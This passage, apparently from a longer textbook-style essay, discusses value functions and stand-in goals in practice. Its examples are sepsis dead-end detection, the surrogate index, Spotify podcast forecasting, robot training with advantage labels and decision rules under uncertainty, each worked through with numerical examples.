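Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Hospitals cannot try treatments at random on septic patients to find the best policy, so in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) asked which treatments to avoid. They define a dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do next.

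They trained two sets of action values on the same hospital records, with γ = 1. The first uses a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise, and the second a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. If all later treatment is the best possible, the first action value, with its sign reversed, is the lowest achievable probability of death after a given treatment. A state is a dead end exactly when this probability is 1 for every treatment. Fatemi and colleagues derive a safety rule from this:

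π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a)

If a treatment leads to death at least 80% of the time even with the best later care, a policy that follows the rule chooses it at most 20% of the time. In a true dead end the rule would forbid every treatment, so it is useful only before the patient reaches one.

The records contain 44 measurements for every four-hour period and distinguish 25 treatments, which combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Because the estimates were imprecise, Fatemi and colleagues raised a red flag when the estimated risk of death was about 25%, rather than 100%, and the estimated chance of recovery was below 75%. They chose these thresholds because they best separated the patients who died from those who survived. A red flag therefore indicates high risk but does not prove that the patient is beyond help.

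The test group had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. Up to 48 hours before death, the method identified 2.7% of those who died as in a dead end, and it wrongly identified 0.2% of the survivors. Those rates amount to about eight correct early warnings and five false ones, so nearly four in ten of them would be wrong. The method also flagged more than 12% of the treatments that dying patients received 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%.

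The greatest weakness is confounding. The records contain only the treatments that doctors chose, and doctors choose partly for reasons that nobody writes down, such as how ill a patient looks. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death from 10% to 5% in mild cases and from 50% to 40% in severe ones, and doctors give it mostly to severe cases:

| Patients | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
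|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mild cases | 20 | 1 | 80 | 8 |
| 100 severe cases | 80 | 32 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 33 | 100 | 18 |

If the records don't show severity, a value function trained on them will predict a 33% risk of death with the drug and 18% without it. A policy based on these predictions would withhold a drug that helps everyone.

Fatemi and colleagues found that survivors and non-survivors had similar clinical scores and estimated values until shortly before the first flag, and concluded that the two groups were not inherently different. But patients whose records match can still differ in ways that were not recorded. Doses also rose sharply at about the time the estimates fell. The treatments may have done harm, or doctors may have been reacting to patients who were already getting worse. Fatemi and colleagues leave this problem to later work. They did not test the method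 at another hospital, and they warn against using a flag as a reason to withhold care.

### The surrogate index

Assigning a treatment at random removes this kind of confounding, but a randomized experiment is slow if the outcome takes years. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two sets of data to shorten the wait. The first comes from an experiment and contains the treatment and some early outcomes. The second comes from other people and contains the same early outcomes and the long-term one, but not the treatment. The surrogate index is the long-term outcome Y that the second dataset predicts from the early outcomes s and a person's background x:

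μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The estimated effect of the treatment is the difference in the average index between treated and untreated people.

The index works like a value function, with the early outcomes as the state and the long-term outcome as the return. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) also point out this similarity in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns each founder one Steady or one Gamble and watches a single step. The experimenter gets the values of Early and Traction from records of older companies, whose founders always played Steady. The average index then equals the action value from before, 0.5 for Steady and 0.36 for Gamble. Without waiting for any company in the experiment to finish, the experimenter learns that a gamble lowers the chance of success by 0.14.

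The method needs three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Among people with the same background, treatment in the experiment does not depend on how they would have fared with or without it. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy.** Once the early outcomes and background are known, the treatment gives no further information about the long-term outcome. This corresponds to the Markov assumption. If gambling uses up cash, so that traction reached by a gamble is worth only 0.4, the true value of Gamble is 0.24 and the index is too high.
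- **Comparability.** The early outcomes predict the same future in both datasets. If the older founders always gambled, their records give lower values for both situations, and the estimated difference shrinks from 0.14 to 0.08.

Researchers cannot test surrogacy with the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Surrogacy could fail for smaller school classes, an example Athey and colleagues mention, because smaller classes may raise later earnings through skills that test scores don't capture.

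They tested the method on a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work, as the World Bank's Development Impact blog explains. They hid the long-term outcomes for the Riverside site and predicted them with data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Using six quarters of early outcomes, their estimate came close to the effect on employment measured over nine years. Its standard error was also 35% smaller than with the actual long-term data, an improvement that would otherwise require about 2.4 times as many participants. Like a TD target, the index varies less because it leaves out later chance events.

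Athey and colleagues knew that six quarters were enough because they had the nine-year results to compare with. Someone evaluating a new programme doesn't have long-term results yet, so Athey and colleagues propose a library of indices that researchers have already checked against long-term results for similar programmes.

Confounding can also return through the second dataset. People with a lot of free time use an app more both this week and next year, so the link between early and late use is stronger than the effect of early use on late use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring this leads to overestimates of long-term effects, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for unobserved confounding. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026),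 which reports the conclusions of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, describes a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora in which estimates from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### Podcasts that people keep listening to

Spotify used to recommend the podcasts that people were most likely to try. Maystre and colleagues instead scored each podcast by multiplying the chance that a person would try it by the number of days they could then be expected to listen to it over the next two months. A show that 10% of people try and return to on two further days scores 0.10 × (1 + 2) = 0.30. A show that only 6% try but return to on six further days scores 0.06 × (1 + 6) = 0.42, so it ranks higher.

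In one live test, each user received a single recommendation. Among users for whom the methods recommended different shows, the new method increased listening to the recommended show over 60 days by 81%, although fewer people tried the show. In a nine-week test that changed one row of recommendations on the home screen, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher in the eighth week. The 1.7% figure is a better guide to the overall benefit because it accounts for listening that the new recommendations displaced.

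The method had no usable data on new shows, because it learned only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) therefore forecast the two-month total from the first days. With enough listeners, eight days of data explained half of the variation between shows, and a month explained 95%.

The forecast starts from what is normal for earlier shows and moves away from it as evidence arrives. Suppose people who discover a show usually return on 3.4 days, one of them in the first week. The first-week average varies between shows with a variance of 0.09 and has a covariance of 0.36 with the two-month total. Individual listeners vary with a variance of 0.9. If the first 100 listeners of a new show return on 1.5 days in the first week, the forecast is

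3.4 + 0.36/(0.09 + 0.9/100) × (1.5 − 1) ≈ 5.2 days

With only 10 listeners it would be 4.4 days, because their average is less reliable. To choose a show, the algorithm draws one plausible value for each show from that show's range of uncertainty and recommends the show with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, still sometimes recommends shows whose value is uncertain.

In simulations with real listening data, the algorithm did almost as well as one that received all 60 days of data immediately. An alternative that used only whether people returned on the second day did well for about a month, but then settled on worse shows.

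Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) report a two-month live test in a longer paper also called *Impatient Bandits*. Days of listening per recommendation shown rose by more than 50% for recently released shows. Across all shows they rose by 7%, with slightly fewer first listens. Spotify then introduced the method for all users. The older system had given every new show the same default forecast, so the larger gain reflects the value of using early data rather than none. The tested version left out the algorithm's deliberate exploration. Its success depended on Spotify's data from earlier shows, because in simulations where the algorithm started without that knowledge, it did no better than waiting 60 days.

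### Robots that learn from their own attempts

The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a value function on household and factory tasks. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's model, which produces movements from camera images and a written instruction. A person judges whether each attempt succeeded. Each step has a reward of −1 and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty, so on a successful attempt the value is minus the number of steps left.

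The training method, RECAP, uses the values to label the robot's experience. If an action's advantage is above a threshold, its label is "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The model learns to imitate all of the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. At work it always receives the positive label. By Bayes' rule, its policy is then

π(a | positive) = π(a) × Pr(positive | a)/Pr(positive)

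so it favours the actions that most often earned a positive label. Amin and colleagues also give this label to every correction by a human operator. *ExToken* (2026), a later robotics paper, notes that RECAP can learn from poor attempts in this way without using policy gradients.

RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations for the task. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. In a stricter test that counted a shirt only if its collar faced up, the robot succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts. PPO did much worse with the same data. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours without a break and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

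The labels can mislead when luck plays a large part. Suppose a founder chose between Steady and Gamble by tossing a coin each time, and a move counts as positive if the forecast rises on the next step. Steady gets the positive label 50% of the time and Gamble 60%, so a policy trained on these labels would gamble more often. If the threshold is lowered so that staying in Early also counts as positive, Steady gets the label 90% of the time and the policy correctly shifts towards Steady. The guarantee that RECAP improves the policy assumes the true advantage, which averages over luck.

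The robot's own choices depend only on inputs that it records, so data from those choices largely avoids the confounding in the hospital data. The robot can also try again after a failure, such as dropping a cup. But people still had to judge the attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. The robot found new approaches only through human corrections or randomness in its policy.

### Choosing a stand-in for the goal

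All four projects replace the real goal with something measurable. Sigerson and colleagues report that early and late effects on online platforms usually have the same sign. At Netflix, decisions after two weeks would have agreed with decisions after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The exceptions often involve the quality of content:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait, for a random group | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
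| YouTube ranked sensational videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

An agent trained on the early effects would have made the wrong choice each time. The workshop's participants still found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, the early value of the same measure, and they distrusted complicated indices that nobody could explain.

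However, agreement on whether to launch a change is a fairly easy test. Deciding whom to offer a discount requires finer distinctions. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of subscriptions to the *Boston Globe*, policies trained on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing practice, but effect estimates from the surrogate index soon became indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

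These measures may not match the real goal, and even a perfect forecast of them would not correct a misspecified reward. For example, someone could listen to a podcast for two months out of enjoyment or out of habit.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A value function predicts outcomes under a particular policy, so people who act on its predictions can change the policy and therefore the outcomes. Suppose a company would succeed half the time with funding, but its investors put the chance at 10% and withdraw. The company fails, which seems to confirm the low forecast. The forecast was roughly right for companies without funding, but it gave the investors no reason to withdraw.

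The intensive-care records may contain the same pattern. The deaths they record include cases in which doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors tend to stop treatment when they consider a patient beyond help, a value function trained on the records will learn that such patients always die, including any whom further treatment could have saved.

Acting against the forecast in some randomly chosen cases shows what would have happened under the other decision. Spotify chose podcasts to recommend to a group of users, then withheld the recommendations. These users were about a tenth as likely to discover the chosen shows as users who saw the recommendations, so the recommendations had caused most of the discoveries. Investors could fund a few unpromising companies at random, but doctors cannot decide at random whether to continue life support.

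### Decisions made only once

Sutton's answer for the ten-year startup needs a first forecast. That forecast has to come from other companies, and the founder must decide which ones are similar enough. Suppose 3 of 10 companies in the same niche succeeded, compared with 100 of 1,000 software companies. The estimated chance of success is then 30%, give or take 14 percentage points, based on the niche, or 10%, give or take 1 point, based on all the software companies.

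The formula behind the podcast forecasts can combine them. If true success rates in different niches typically vary by about 5 percentage points around 10%, the estimate for this niche is

0.10 + 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.1 × 0.9/10) × (0.30 − 0.10) ≈ 0.14

The estimate depends on how much niches vary. If they vary by 20 points instead of 5, it is 26%. Spotify could measure this variation from hundreds of earlier shows, but a founder in a new kind of business may have nothing to measure it from.

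One company's success or failure can hardly confirm or refute a forecast that gave it a 14% chance of success. We can check a forecaster by collecting many of their forecasts about different events and seeing whether about 14% of the events they gave a 14% chance happen. The result is weak evidence about their forecast for a decision unlike any of the others.

Anyone who accepts the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms should maximize expected utility even in a decision they make only once. Some people object that an average means nothing in such a case, but the axioms do not assume that the decision is repeated. However, someone who decides only once cannot learn the probabilities by trying.

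The list of outcomes may also be incomplete. Fatemi and colleagues include only discharge and death as outcomes, so a patient discharged with permanent kidney damage counts as a full success. The founder's table has no row for a lawsuit or an offer to buy the company. Adding a row for "anything else" does not help much, because the founder would have to give it a probability and a value without knowing what it contains.

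### Choosing without probabilities

A founder who cannot estimate a probability may still be able to put limits on it. Suppose the chance that Gamble leads to Traction is between 0.3 and 0.95, and the other probabilities are known. Always gambling then succeeds between 16% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for always playing Steady. Under the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in the 1940s, the founder chooses the option with the best worst case, which is Steady. Under the minimax regret rule, the founder chooses the option whose worst shortfall against the best alternative is smallest. Steady can fall short by at most 9 percentage points and Gamble by at most 34, so the founder again chooses Steady.

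Both rules give the right answer in the original example, where the chance is 0.6. Gamble is better only if the chance is above 0.83, so the founder just needs to know whether it is above that.

Simple rules can also beat estimates from too little data. A founder who tries each policy in five companies and adopts the more successful one, tossing a coin if they tie, will wrongly choose Gamble about 31% of the time. The rule "never risk the company while you can try again" avoids this mistake. But someone has to know that the rule suits the situation, and it would be wrong if the investors were very impatient.

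Worst-case choice (maximin) has its own problems. It would make the founder prefer a known 17% chance of success to a chance that could be anywhere from 16% to 59%. It also depends on which possibilities the founder lists. If one of them is that an unforeseen event ruins the company under either policy, both policies have a worst case of 0 and maximin ranks them equally.

Defenders of value functions can reply that these rules still rank outcomes. Maximin requires knowing which outcome is worst, and minimax regret requires knowing by how much one outcome is better than another. An agent can even compute worst-case values with a modified Bellman equation:

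V(s) = maxₐ minₚ Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

The minimum covers every table of probabilities p that the agent considers possible, chosen separately for each situation and action.

This reply defends goals and values but not the whole reward hypothesis, which requires maximizing an expected value. Suppose a founder can sell umbrellas, which succeed only in a wet summer, or sun cream, which succeeds only in a dry one, and has no idea how likely a wet summer is. Each product's worst-case chance of success is 0. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a 50% chance of success whatever the weather, so a founder following maximin would prefer the coin toss to either product. Like the goal of maximizing the lower of two expected returns, this preference violates the independence axiom. If the coin lands on umbrellas, the worst-case chance is 0 again, so a founder who keeps following maximin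 would want to toss again.
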